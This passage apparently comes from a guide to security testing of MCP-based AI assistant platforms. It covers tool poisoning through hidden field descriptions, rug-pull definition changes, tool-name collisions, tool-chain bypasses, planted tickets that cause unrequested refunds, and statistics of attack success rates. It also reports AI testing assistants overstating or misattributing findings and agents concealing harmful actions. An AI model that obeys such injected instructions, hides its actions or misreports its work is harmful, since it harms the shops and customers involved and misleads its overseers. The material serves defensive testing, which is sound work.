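NSA also warns that a server the user has already approved can often change its tools without new approval. Testing for this belongs with the tests of tool descriptions and updates.

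Testers' own tools can be vulnerable. MCP Inspector, a program that developers use to test MCP servers, had a flaw (CVE-2025-49596) that let attackers run code on the machine running it. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw. *AI Security*, by the security company Tenable, presents a vulnerability that Tenable found in the same program as an example of what missing authentication can lead to. A tester's laptop may hold the client's source code, tokens and findings, so it is safer to run such tools on a separate virtual machine that holds nothing else.

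The NSA advises organisations to scan their networks regularly for open or unapproved MCP servers. The company should check how its scanner recognises them. Padilla relied on the opening handshake, as did Zhou and colleagues. This method would miss a server that supports only the July version.

### Worked example: four tools and three identities

The company's server lists two tools, ticket search and refund. In the source code, the testers find two more that supervisors once used for monthly reports. One starts an export of a shop's tickets and returns a handle, and the other returns the finished file for that handle.

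The testers first make all four calls as shop A's supervisor, and all four work. The export contains only invented tickets and a canary, and its handle is 118. The testers then repeat the calls without a token, again as a worker at shop A, and again as a worker at shop B. Every call requests shop A's data, and only supervisors should be able to use the export tools.

| Call | No token | Worker at shop A | Worker at shop B |
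|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a shop A ticket | Refused | Ticket | Refused |
| Refund $80 on a shop A order | Refused | Refund | Refused |
| Start an export of shop A's tickets | Refused | Handle returned; should be refused | Refused |
| Read export 118 | Refused | File returned; should be refused | File returned; should be refused |

Nine of the 12 results are correct. The repaired ticket search checks the shop number against the worker's token. The tool that starts an export also checks the shop, but not the worker's role. The tool that reads an export checks only that the token is valid, so a worker at shop B can read shop A's tickets by trying handles in order.

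Browsers can't reach this server, and the two export tools aren't in the model's prompt. To check whether an attacker could still use them, the testers again replace the model with a fixed program. While a worker from shop B is logged in, the program writes a call to read export 118. The host forwards the call even though the server never listed the tool, and the server returns the file. An attacker could therefore expose the export by planting a ticket that names the tool, if the model then wrote the same call.

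Both export tools should check the role and shop on every call, or the company should delete them if nobody uses them. The host should also refuse any tool that isn't on its list. If the company keeps the tools, the testers repeat all 12 calls after the repair, along with the supervisor's four calls, which should still work.

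## Testing MCP tool descriptions, updates and combinations

After testing what a caller can do to the company's MCP server, the testers spend one more day on what a server can do to the host and its model. Even a server with correct logins and no network flaws can influence the model through its tool descriptions and results.

The testers write a small MCP server of their own and connect it to the copy's host, next to the company's server and the email stand-in. It offers one harmless tool, which returns the shops' opening hours, and it records every call it receives. During the day they change its descriptions, names and behaviour. (Most of the studies below use "client" for the whole host application.)

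### Hostile tool descriptions

Tool poisoning means putting instructions for the model into a tool's definition. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, point out that attackers can put these instructions in the descriptions of a tool's input fields as well as in its main description. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected 1,856 tool definitions from 100 servers. On average, a tool's field descriptions contained about 100 tokens and its main description 55. A reviewer who reads only the main description would miss almost two-thirds of the text.

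For the first test, the testers add an optional text field called "note" to the opening-hours tool. In the field's description, they instruct the model to look up the newest ticket, which contains a canary, and copy its text into the note. A worker at shop A then asks only when the shop closes. The platform fails if the canary arrives in the log of the testers' server. As a baseline, the testers ask the same question with a clean description before running the test.

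A poisoned tool description can work even if the model never calls the tool. In the second test, the description of the opening-hours tool contains an instruction to add a certain phrase to every email. A worker asks the assistant to email a customer, and the testers look for the phrase in the test mailbox. The testers' server receives no call, so its log would contain nothing unusual.

A well-designed host limits the damage if the model follows such text. It shows each tool's complete definition, including the field descriptions, to the person who approves the server, and it offers a tool only for tasks that need it. It also shows the worker every value in a call before sending it, which the Model Context Protocol recommends to protect against leaks.

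### How seven clients handled poisoned tools

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tested Claude Desktop, Cursor, Cline, Continue, Gemini CLI, Claude Code and Langflow in November 2025. They connected each client to a local server with a poisoned tool and sent an ordinary request, such as to add two numbers. They called the result unsafe if the attack succeeded undetected, partial if it ran with warnings or limits, and safe if the client prevented it.

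| What the poisoned tool was meant to achieve | Safe | Partial | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read private files and pass on their contents | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Record the user's other tool calls | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Show a link that hides its destination | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Download and run a script | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Cursor produced four of the five unsafe results, and Cline produced the other. No client was safe in all four tests. Five of the seven clients accepted tool descriptions without checking them, and the other two checked them only partially.

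Much of the protection came from the model, usually Claude Sonnet 4.5, refusing to follow the instructions. A company could lose that protection by switching models, so it should repeat these tests after each switch. Huang and colleagues also found that users of Claude Desktop and Cline had to scroll sideways in the approval box to see long values. A tester can check for this on the example platform by putting a canary at the end of a long note and asking a colleague whether the canary is visible.

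The table doesn't reliably rank the clients. Gemini CLI and Langflow ran different models from the others, and the procedure doesn't include repeat attempts. Gemini CLI and Claude Code passed the link test because they couldn't produce such links in a terminal. Cursor and Cline ran the script "when explicitly instructed", apparently by the user, so those two results show little about what a poisoned description can do alone. The tested versions are also a year old.

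### Two tools with the same name

A tool's name only has to be unique within its own server, so the Model Context Protocol recommends that hosts distinguish between tools from different servers, for example by adding a prefix for each server. It also advises against using the name a server reports for itself, because two servers can report the same one. The host has to take the prefix from somewhere the server can't control, such as the host's own configuration.

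The testers give their opening-hours tool the same name as the company's ticket search tool, and their server the same reported name as the company's server. They then replace the model with a fixed program that calls ticket search with an invented order number. If that number appears in the testers' log, the host has sent the shop's data to the wrong server. They repeat the test with the servers connected in the opposite order, in case the host keeps whichever tool it loaded last.

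A sound host gives each tool a distinct name and refuses a call that uses only the name the tools share. It also keeps approvals separate, so if a worker has chosen "always allow" for the company's ticket search, the testers' tool still needs approval. The testers then put the real model back and count how often it chooses their tool, because a persuasive description can lead the model to call a tool even when the host routes every call correctly.

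### Definitions that change after approval

In what researchers call a rug pull, a server that behaved well when someone approved it later becomes malicious. The testers check for this by having the company approve the plain opening-hours tool and then adding the note field and its instruction.

A server should notify subscribed clients when its tool list changes, but a hostile server can skip the notification. The testers therefore try the change with and without one. They also wait for the host's cached list to expire, which takes five minutes in Model Context Protocol's own example, because a host that hasn't yet fetched the new definition might seem to have blocked it. A sound host withdraws the tool, shows what has changed and waits for approval. The host fails if the new text appears in the logged prompt before approval.

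Few products seem to ask for new approval when a tool starts accepting more inputs. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) surveyed eight clients and scanners and found none that does, though it couldn't determine the behaviour of two. One scanner, mcp-scan, had compared only descriptions, so it would have missed a new input field.

Tool lists can vary with the caller's credentials, so a supplier could show a harmless definition to a reviewer's account and a different one to the live platform. The company should approve the definition that the server returns for the live platform's credentials.

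### A census of changing servers

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measures how often servers change what they advertise. In August 2026, Kraishan downloaded the full public MCP registry, a directory in which anyone can list a server. It held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, the study compared each version with the next. The registry records a server's description, software packages and network addresses but not its tool definitions, so this comparison couldn't detect a change like the new note field.

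Of those 8,900 servers, 51.1% changed at least one of the recorded items, and 40.6% made at least one silent change, in which the description or destination changed but the identifiers stayed the same. Many of these changes were probably harmless, since 36.4% of the servers rewrote their description, and even a spelling correction counts as a rewrite.

The 370 servers (4.2%) whose address moved to a different host under the same registry name are more worrying. A client that follows the registry entry will send its requests, and any private data in them, to the new host.

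None of this proves malice. A company that changes its hosting provider produces the same record as an attacker who takes over a server, and Kraishan thinks most of the 370 moves were routine. The census didn't involve running any servers or contacting their addresses, so it couldn't establish who controlled the new hosts. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding in a scan of their source code. Kraishan's explanation is that poorly managed projects tend to have both silent changes and serious flaws in their code.

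The census shows that an approval can go out of date quickly. Of the servers that changed, at least half did so on the day they first appeared.

The scan found no tool poisoning in 14,353 servers, but it had no descriptions to check for most of them because it recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories it covered. It would also miss disguised instructions. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier study that reported tool poisoning and similar problems in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers. The two studies used different detection methods, and neither figure is a reliable estimate of how common tool poisoning is.

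Kraishan recommends pinning, in which the client on first use records a server's host address and a digest (fingerprint) of its package, then alerts the user if either changes. For a server that runs elsewhere, like the email supplier's, the company can pin the address and the tool definitions but not the code that implements the tools.

### Servers on the user's own machine

Some MCP servers are programs that run on the user's computer. The company's developers might use one to let a coding assistant read log files. Unless the client restricts it, the program has the same privileges as the client. It can open the developer's other files without misleading the model or needing a tool call.

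Many clients install local MCP servers with one click. The Model Context Protocol requires these clients to show the exact command in full and wait for approval before running it. The protocol's proposal on local servers warns that people may get used to running anything labelled an MCP server.

The testers install their own server on a disposable virtual machine in the usual way, with a start command long enough that a small dialog box might cut off the end. When it starts, the server tries to read a canary file outside its own folder, create an empty file beside it, and contact the testers' web server. A sound client shows the full command, waits for approval, and then runs the server in a sandbox that blocks all three attempts. The specification only recommends a sandbox, so a client without one may still comply, but the testers should report the access anyway.

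The start command may also specify the latest version of the package, in which case the code can change at any launch. To test this, the testers put a second version in a private package registry and restart the client. If the new version runs without approval, the company should specify an exact version and check the package's digest.

Remote servers can sometimes reach the user's computer too. Shen and colleagues describe a flaw (CVE-2025-6514) in mcp-remote, a program that links clients to remote servers. A malicious server could send a crafted login address that made the program run commands on the user's computer. To check for similar flaws, the testers' server first returns a login address that isn't a web address, which the client should reject. It then returns the address of the canary page on the copy's internal network, which the host should not fetch.

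### Tool chains

Two tools can each pass their own checks and still be dangerous together. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but refuses those on a list of dangerous ones. An attacker uses the first tool to write a forbidden command into a file, then asks the second to run the file. The second tool checks the request but not the contents of the file, so the command runs.

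Ordinary code analysis tends to miss this because neither tool calls the other. The model or the user chooses the order while the platform is running. Zha and colleagues built a program called SCAN-MCP to look for such chains:

1. It finds each tool in a server's source code, along with the code that the tool runs.
2. A language model identifies where outside data enters each tool and what risky operations the tool can perform.
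3. For each ordered pair of tools on the server, the model judges whether the first could supply data to the second or make it possible to use. Fixed rules then keep chains of up to four tools that start with untrusted input and end in a risky operation.
4. The model outlines an exploit and predicts a visible effect, such as a new file. SCAN-MCP counts this as a report.
5. For a sample of servers, a person tries the exploit on an isolated machine and checks for the predicted effect.

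SCAN-MCP analysed 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools and produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 involved chains. A random sample of 100 servers had 150 reports, and analysts confirmed 124 of them (83%), including 19 of the 20 that involved chains. For each of these 19, the analysts ran the last tool alone from the same starting state and the effect never occurred, which is good evidence that the earlier steps were necessary.

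The total of 27,123 is the number of reports, not vulnerabilities. Nobody tried to reproduce the reports outside the sample, and several reports can describe the same flaw. Merging similar reports leaves 25,511 groups, but the number of distinct flaws is still unknown.

Taking 83% of the total wouldn't solve the problem, because the sampled servers averaged 1.5 reports each, compared with 2.7 in the full collection. Servers with at least 50 tools produced 31% of all chain reports but none of those in the sample, so the accuracy of reports on these servers is unknown. The total also omits real flaws. When SCAN-MCP ran on the same 100 servers with its filters turned off, it produced 519 reports instead of 150, and analysts confirmed 44 more flaws.

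SCAN-MCP searches only for chains within one server, but the example platform's tools are spread across two. There are few enough tools for the testers to check the pairs by hand. Suppose the company restricts emails to the address stored in a customer's account, then adds a tool that updates this address. A fixed program first tries to email a test mailbox that isn't in the account, and the host blocks the email. The testers reset the copy, and the program changes the stored address to that mailbox before sending the same email. If the email arrives, the two tools together have bypassed the restriction. One fix is to require a worker to approve the first email after an address change.

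### Worked example: the email tool's new definition

Suppose the company approved the supplier's email server in June and now wants to know what has changed. The live host receives the current definition in the tool list, so the company can copy it from its own logs. The testers don't have to contact the supplier's server, which is out of scope. A program puts the fields of both versions in the same order, so that reordering doesn't count as a change, then compares the versions and checks whether the server's address has changed.

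| Difference | Renewed approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The server's address is on a different host | Yes, before the host sends anything more | The company doesn't know who now receives the emails |
| There is a new optional "bcc" field | Yes | The model can send hidden copies to another address |
| The default reply address is the supplier's, not the shop's | Yes | Customers' replies go elsewhere, even though the host's calls haven't changed |
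| The description asks the model to include the earlier conversation | Yes, and the company should refuse | The supplier would receive private data |
| The description has a spelling correction | Yes, after a quick look | The text enters the prompt, and a program can't reliably distinguish a correction from an instruction |
| The tool has a new "read-only" label | Yes | The label is wrong, and a host that trusts it may stop asking for confirmation |
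| The maximum email length is shorter | No | The model can do less than before |

The "bcc" field is easy to overlook because the change is backward compatible, which only means that every old call still works. Ameur and colleagues propose that an approval should remain valid after an update only if the update allows no new values for inputs that determine what a tool acts on, where data goes or how an action runs. They found real updates that fail this test. One gave Desktop Commander, a server that can run commands, a field that lets the model choose the command interpreter.

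They also counted how often different rules would ask for renewed approval of existing tools, using 604 releases of 39 servers.

| Rule: ask again if | Requests for approval |
|---|---|
| The inputs or description change in any way | 2,004 |
| The inputs change in any way | 1,197 |
| An input might accept something new | 645 |
| An old call might stop working | 617 |

The last two rules trigger prompts almost equally often, but for different changes. The compatibility rule accepted 580 changes without a prompt, 412 of which allowed new input. At least 76 of those added or widened an input that affects the target, the destination or how the tool runs. Most of the cases flagged by a search of field names came from two packages, so the study doesn't give a general rate.

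The third rule doesn't cover changes to descriptions, so it can't replace reading the text. The company has only one outside tool, so it can review every difference. A company with hundreds could apply the third rule to inputs and have people review new wording separately. None of the rules would detect a change if the supplier kept the same definition but started copying every email to someone else.

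Finally, the testers check that the host enforces the decision on the "bcc" field. They load the new definition into the email stand-in, and a fixed program writes an email with a hidden copy to a second test mailbox. The host must refuse this email until the company approves the field, though it can keep sending ordinary emails under the old definition. After approval, the same call should deliver the email to both mailboxes. In a separate run, the testers move the stand-in to a different address. The host should then stop all emails until someone at the company confirms the move with the supplier.

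## Measuring attacks that succeed only some of the time

By now the testers have several attacks that work in some runs and fail in others, and a single day to measure how often each one works. Software runs most of the tests, but the testers decide what to repeat, what counts as a success, and what conclusions the results can support.

### How much a series of failures proves

Suppose a planted ticket causes an unrequested refund in 2% of runs. A tester who tries it once has a 98% chance of seeing no refund. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n runs is 1 - (1 - p)^n. For 50 runs at 2%, that is 1 - 0.98^50, or about 64%. The attacker may need to send only one ticket to get 50 runs, because a ticket that stays in the queue enters the prompt each time a worker asks for a summary.

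If the testers see no success in n runs, they can use the same formula to bound the attack's success rate. They solve (1 - p)^n = 0.05 for p, which gives a 95% upper bound, because any higher rate would produce n straight failures less than 5% of the time. The last column below uses the 15 cents per run assumed earlier.

| Runs without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
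| 1 | 95% | $0.15 |
| 10 | 26% | $1.50 |
| 50 | 5.8% | $7.50 |
| 299 | 1.0% | $45 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | $449 |

For 50 runs or more, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same bound.

When some runs succeed, the true success rate could be higher or lower than the measured one. In the agent tests, the model wrote a refund call for the $80 order in 6 of 40 runs. That is 15%, but the 95% interval is about 6% to 30%. The report should give the counts and the interval with the percentage.

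The acceptable bound depends on the harm. OWASP AI Exchange warns against dismissing a high-impact outcome just because testers rarely saw it. A 1% chance of a fraudulent refund matters to a shop that receives hundreds of tickets a day.

Running each of 200 attacks 299 times would cost almost $9,000, so the testers first run many attacks a few times each, then repeat the most harmful and most successful ones. They need to calculate success rates from the repeat runs alone, because some attacks do well in the first stage by luck. If 200 tickets all had a true success rate of 5% and the testers ran each 20 times, about three would succeed four or more times. A tester would pick those three for the report, and they would seem to work at least 20% of the time.

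### What the formulas leave out

The runs have to be independent. If the platform caches answers or the agent keeps notes, one run can affect the next, so the testers reset their copy of the platform before each run. If the company has turned off random sampling, 50 runs may give little more information than one.

A more serious limit is that 299 clean runs of one ticket don't measure how often other tickets would succeed. A reworded version might work half the time. Running 299 different attacks from a public list is a broader test, but the bound then applies only to attacks drawn at random from that list. Real attackers instead drop attacks that fail and improve those that nearly work.

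### Attempts, attacks and scenarios

An attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach a harmful result defined in advance. People also use the term for the share of attacks, or of scenarios, that succeed at least once. On the example platform, a scenario combines a route and a goal, such as using a ticket to get a refund. An attack is one text, and an attempt is one run of that text. Suppose the testers write ten attacks for each of four scenarios and run each attack 20 times.

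| Scenario | Successful attempts | Attacks that worked at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket leads to a refund | 24 of 200 | 5 of 10 |
| Ticket leads to an email | 6 of 200 | 3 of 10 |
| Product page leads to a search for other customers' tickets | 2 of 200 | 1 of 10 |
| Email result leads to a second email | 0 of 200 | 0 of 10 |
| Total | 32 of 800 (4%) | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |

Attacks succeeded at least once in three of the four scenarios, and the success rate is 4%, 22.5% or 75%, depending on the unit. The first figure describes a typical attempt. The third is closer to what the company wants to know about a persistent attacker, but it tends to rise with more attempts, so it means little without the number of attempts. The gap can be just as wide in published results. In the Gray Swan competition, Dziemian and colleagues counted 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 as successful, and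 those successes covered 13 of 37 scenarios.

The success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants in that competition could read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, so the 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The rate depends on the definition of success as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its published rate was 8.5% because the agent also had to conceal the action for the attack to count. An unrequested refund costs the shop the same whether or not the assistant mentions it, so the testers should count both concealed and disclosed actions.

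Comparisons between studies often mix these units. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined two jailbreaking methods with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first rate was based on the best of 392 responses to each harmful request, and the second on a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the comparison doesn't establish which method is better. The paper also tested an old model, Llama 2, by sending it harmful requests without a jailbreak, 50 times each, with very random sampling. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

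### What happens with repeated attempts

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a January 2025 experiment by CAISI, a part of NIST then called the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public test framework with simulated office, travel, chat and banking tools. While doing an ordinary task, the agent came across planted instructions to do something else.

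Across five harmful tasks, the attacks succeeded an average of 57% of the time on the first try. When the staff tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. These averages combine very different harms, from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. Running a malicious script was serious and often succeeded, while stealing files succeeded less often but would do great damage.

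If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each try, almost all would have succeeded within 25 tries. The average reached only 80% because some attacks kept failing. Later results show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports rates for very strong attacks on that model, and VentureBeat gives rates for a Claude Opus 4.6 agent operating a graphical interface without safeguards.

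| Target | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Measured | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks | 57% | 25 | 80% | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |

The formula overestimates because it applies one average rate to a mixture of easy and hard cases. A lower true figure doesn't necessarily make the system safer. For example, one set of ten tickets might each work 2% of the time, while in another set of ten, one works 20% of the time and the rest never do. Both sets average 2%. After 50 runs of each ticket, about six of the first set will have worked at least once, but only one of the second. However, an attacker who finds that one ticket and sends it ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success, compared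 with 18% for any ticket in the first set. Testers should therefore report the best attack separately from the average.

Rates on current models are much lower. In September 2026, Anthropic reported results from a Gray Swan benchmark with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The chance of a successful attack on Claude Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. The lowest rate for another developer's model was 9.2% with 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. The attacks came from competitions against other models, so these figures measure how well existing attacks transfer, which is an easier test than attacks tailored to the model being tested.

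### Fixed test sets and attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks makes it possible to compare two versions of a platform, but its results can be reassuring long after attackers have moved on. In the 2025 experiment, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers then wrote new attacks for the model, using some of the simulated office tasks, and tried them on office tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. Jannawar (2026), in *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, had a similar result on a smaller scale. Targets that resisted a library of 279 prompts gave way within three to five rounds of automated rewriting. (The attacks on published defences by Nasr and colleagues, described earlier, point the same way.)

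The result of an adaptive test depends on how good the attacker is. Anthropic's September figures include results for two versions of Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, on the same 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts at each. The figures below are for models with extended thinking and without the extra detectors that Anthropic uses in its products.

| Attacker | Opus 5, attempts | Opus 5, scenarios | Fable 5.1, attempts | Fable 5.1, scenarios |
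|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Shade | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |

Opus 5 looks safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but less safe against the stronger one. Gray Swan trained both attackers on the test scenarios, and Anthropic regards the stronger version as a stress test, not a forecast of real attacks. Still, a buyer who saw only the first row would have chosen Opus 5, which failed nine times in ten against the stronger attacker.

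A safety classifier redirected many of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and every successful attack in the stronger test came through Opus 4.8. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The example platform may also switch models when its main provider is busy, so the testers should log which model answered each run and report each model's attack success rate separately.

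For the example platform, the testers keep a fixed set of attacks for comparing versions and spend part of the day adapting the best ones. They record the hours, the number of attempts, what the attacker knew and what feedback it received, because failing after an hour is a different result from failing after a week. Following CAISI, they develop attacks on half of the staff questions and measure them on the other half.

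They also count distinct techniques. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large number of successful attacks may be one attack repeated. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates from their data, but 63 of the attacks they analysed were small variations on one template, all from a single participant. The template told the agent that it was in a simulation, and it worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Reporting each variation as a separate finding would overstate the number of distinct problems.

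### Automated judges

With hundreds of runs, testers often have a language model judge which attacks succeeded. Small error rates can ruin the result when successes are rare. Suppose the true success rate is 2%, and the judge catches 95% of successes but wrongly flags 3% of failures. In 10,000 runs, this happens:

| | Flagged as a success | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 190 | 10 | 200 |
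| Attack failed | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 484 | 9,516 | 10,000 |

Only 190 of the 484 flags, or about 39%, are correct. The measured success rate is 4.8%, more than double the true rate. If the company fixed the weakness completely, the judge's false flags would still produce a measured rate of about 3%.

In the general formula from Chouldechova and colleagues, the expected measured rate is the judge's catch rate times the true rate, plus its false-alarm rate times the share of attempts that fail. Testers who know both of the judge's rates can solve for the true rate, which is 2% with the numbers above. But the result is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate were really 4%, the same 484 flags would mean a true rate of only 0.9%.

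A judge's error rates can also differ between the systems being compared. In an example from the same paper, two systems have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge more often misses successful attacks on the first system and more often counts failed attacks as successes on the second. In a real case cited in the paper, two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models.

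Using a program to check the payment provider's records and the test mailboxes, as in the agent tests, avoids most of this trouble. A program that looks only for one expected tool call can miss, for example, an $80 refund split into two of $40, so it is better to compare the accounts before and after each run.

Some results still need a judge. For example, if the assistant paraphrases shop B's refund policy in an answer to shop A, there may be no string to search for. The testers then have to measure the judge's errors by comparing its decisions with people's decisions on a sample of runs from their own platform.

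Jannawar did this for a judge that sorted chatbot responses. The judge's labels matched those of two cybersecurity professionals on 94.5% of 91 sampled records, and it never confused a success with a failure. That is encouraging, but with only 91 records, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such confusions is about 3.2%, roughly the error rate that spoiled the example above. To show with 95% confidence that a judge wrongly flags fewer than 1% of failures, people would need to check 299 failed runs and find no false alarms. A random sample is an inefficient way to measure missed successes because it will contain hardly any successes. Testers can instead give the judge 100 runs that they know succeeded and count how many it catches.

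### Comparing results before and after a fix

Suppose a planted ticket makes the assistant add an outside image to its answer, and the canary reaches the testers' web server in 12 of 40 runs. The company adds a detector that screens tickets. The testers run the same ticket 40 more times and the canary never arrives.

Luck is a poor explanation for the difference. If the detector had no effect and the 12 successes were scattered at random over all 80 runs, the chance of all 12 falling in the first 40 would be about 1 in 11,000. The testers can conclude that this ticket now succeeds less often.

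If an attack fails in all 40 test runs, testers can't conclude that it never succeeds. The 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is still 7.2%, and an attack that works 5% of the time would fail all 40 runs about one time in eight. Claiming a rate below 1% at the same confidence level would require 299 runs without a success.

Smaller differences are often due to chance. If the ticket had worked in only 2 of the first 40 runs, there would be a 25% chance of both successes falling in that group by luck. In its July 2026 tests of Opus 5, Anthropic found 11 successes in 2,800 attempts without extra safeguards and 12 with them, and rightly treated the difference as noise. All the successes in each set of runs came from one of the 14 scenarios, so the attempts provided much less evidence than 2,800 independent ones would have.

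Even a clear difference between two results may come from a change in the test. Anthropic's published attack success rate for Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, with 15 attempts, rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September. On the coding scenarios, it rose from 0.56% of attempts to 2.68%. By September, Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks to the benchmark, and the tests had begun to include requests redirected to another model. More than half of the valid responses in the September coding test came from Opus 4.8, which had been much easier to attack in July. The higher rates alone therefore don't show that Opus 5 had become less secure.

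The testers can avoid this on the example platform by alternating runs with the detector on and runs with it off, 40 of each, all on the same day and with nothing else changed. They also check that the assistant still summarises harmless tickets, in case the detector is blocking every ticket.

Then a tester who knows how the detector works spends an hour rewriting the ticket. If a new version gets the canary out in 5 of 40 runs, the detector has stopped one wording but the weakness remains. If the company instead has the web application remove outside images, the testers can check the repair directly with the fixed program.

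## Human review of automated and AI-generated findings

When testing ends, the testers have their own notes and a list of suspected weaknesses from the scanner and from an AI agent that worked alongside them. Suppose the list has 64 entries and the plan allows two days for reviewing findings and writing the report. If reviewing takes one of those days, each entry gets seven and a half minutes, which is rarely long enough to reproduce a weakness.

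### From candidate to confirmed finding

A candidate finding, or suspected weakness, becomes a reported finding once a person or program has described an exploit and its expected effect, and a confirmed finding once a person has reproduced that effect. These levels come from Zha and colleagues, who developed the tool-chain scanner SCAN-MCP. The reviewer works through the list like this:

1. Check the scope. The reviewer compares every address the tool contacted with the target list. If a finding concerns the supplier's real email server, the reviewer tells the company what the tool did and doesn't repeat it.
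2. Merge duplicates. If one repair would fix five reports, they are one finding.
3. Read the raw log. The request and response that the report relies on should both be there. If they aren't, the model may have invented them.
4. Reproduce the finding from a clean state. The reviewer resets the copy, logs in with a fresh account and follows only the written steps. An exploit that depended on a supervisor's leftover cookie will fail at this point.
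5. Rule out other causes. The reviewer empties the cache and sends a control request that should fail. A rate limit can slow a response enough to suggest a timing flaw, or refuse a request that the access check would have let through.
6. Establish the impact with as little intrusion as possible. Reading one canary is enough, and the reviewer stops there.

Suppose seven of the 64 entries are out of scope and the other 57 merge into 19. The reviewer now has 25 minutes for each.

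Some findings will remain undecided. Analysts couldn't confirm 26 of the SCAN-MCP reports, including some that needed a login or storage service the analysts didn't have. A finding like that stays on the list, marked as unconfirmed, with the reason.

AI-written reports need particular care because they can contain errors that a quick reading won't reveal. In *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 40 people tested identical copies of a network for eight hours, 20 of them with an AI assistant. One assistant described a suspected password-reset flaw as an account takeover, although nobody had reset a password or logged in. One report attributed stolen credentials to the wrong machine. Assistants also left out results from earlier in the session. The 20 assisted testers produced 2,250 files of logs and other output, and the evidence for a single finding was often spread across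 several files. Testers can save reviewers much of the searching by making their tools cite the exact log entries behind each claim.

### Grades of evidence

The strength of a finding depends largely on who controls the evidence for it. The table runs from weak to strong.

| Evidence | Example | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Text pattern | The reply contains the words of a database error | A manual in the index quotes that error |
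| Status code | A login attempt returns code 200, "OK" | The server sent back its login page |
| Timing difference | A search with a planted delay takes five seconds longer | The server was busy or limiting requests |
| Tester's secret | Shop B's canary appears in an answer to shop A | A colleague had pasted it into shop A |
| Effect in a separate record | The payment provider's log contains a refund | Another test caused it, if both used the same order |

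Fujiyama and Shamim (2026), in *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, examined whether an attacker can fake the evidence that automated security tests use to confirm findings. They attacked 15 automatic checks in one AI-assisted testing system and fooled nine. All nine relied on responses that an attacker could control, including status codes and timing. The six checks that were not fooled used a secret created by the tester, a callback to a separate server, or a second reading of the stored data.

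The researchers then predicted the results for 16 more checks before attacking them. They were right about 13. After one wrong prediction, they widened the definition of what the attacker could do to include inserting line breaks, and all 16 predictions were correct under that definition.

An ordinary scanner's "confirmed" label often rests on weak evidence, because 95.8% of 12,203 checks in public scanner templates read only what the scanned host had written. A text-matching rule failed when the attacker controlled 2% of the response, or about six characters, whereas the typical AI judge failed at about 50%. Moving the decisive evidence to a place the attacker couldn't write to cut successful forgeries from 97% to zero.

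That protection fails if the scanned host is hostile, because the host receives the callback address and could visit it without having the flaw. On the example platform, accidental false evidence is more likely than deliberate, because the testers have filled the copy with planted text, any of which could trigger a text check.

### ARTEMIS and ten professionals

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., December 2025) compared ten professionals with several AI agents on a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 hosts. Each professional worked for up to ten hours, and the researchers counted only the agents' first ten hours. The score combined each finding's technical difficulty and severity.

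ARTEMIS, the researchers' own system, has a supervising model that starts other agents in parallel and a module that tries to reproduce findings before submitting them. The researchers ran it once with a mixture of models and once with GPT-5 alone.

| | Submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 (82%) | 95.2 |
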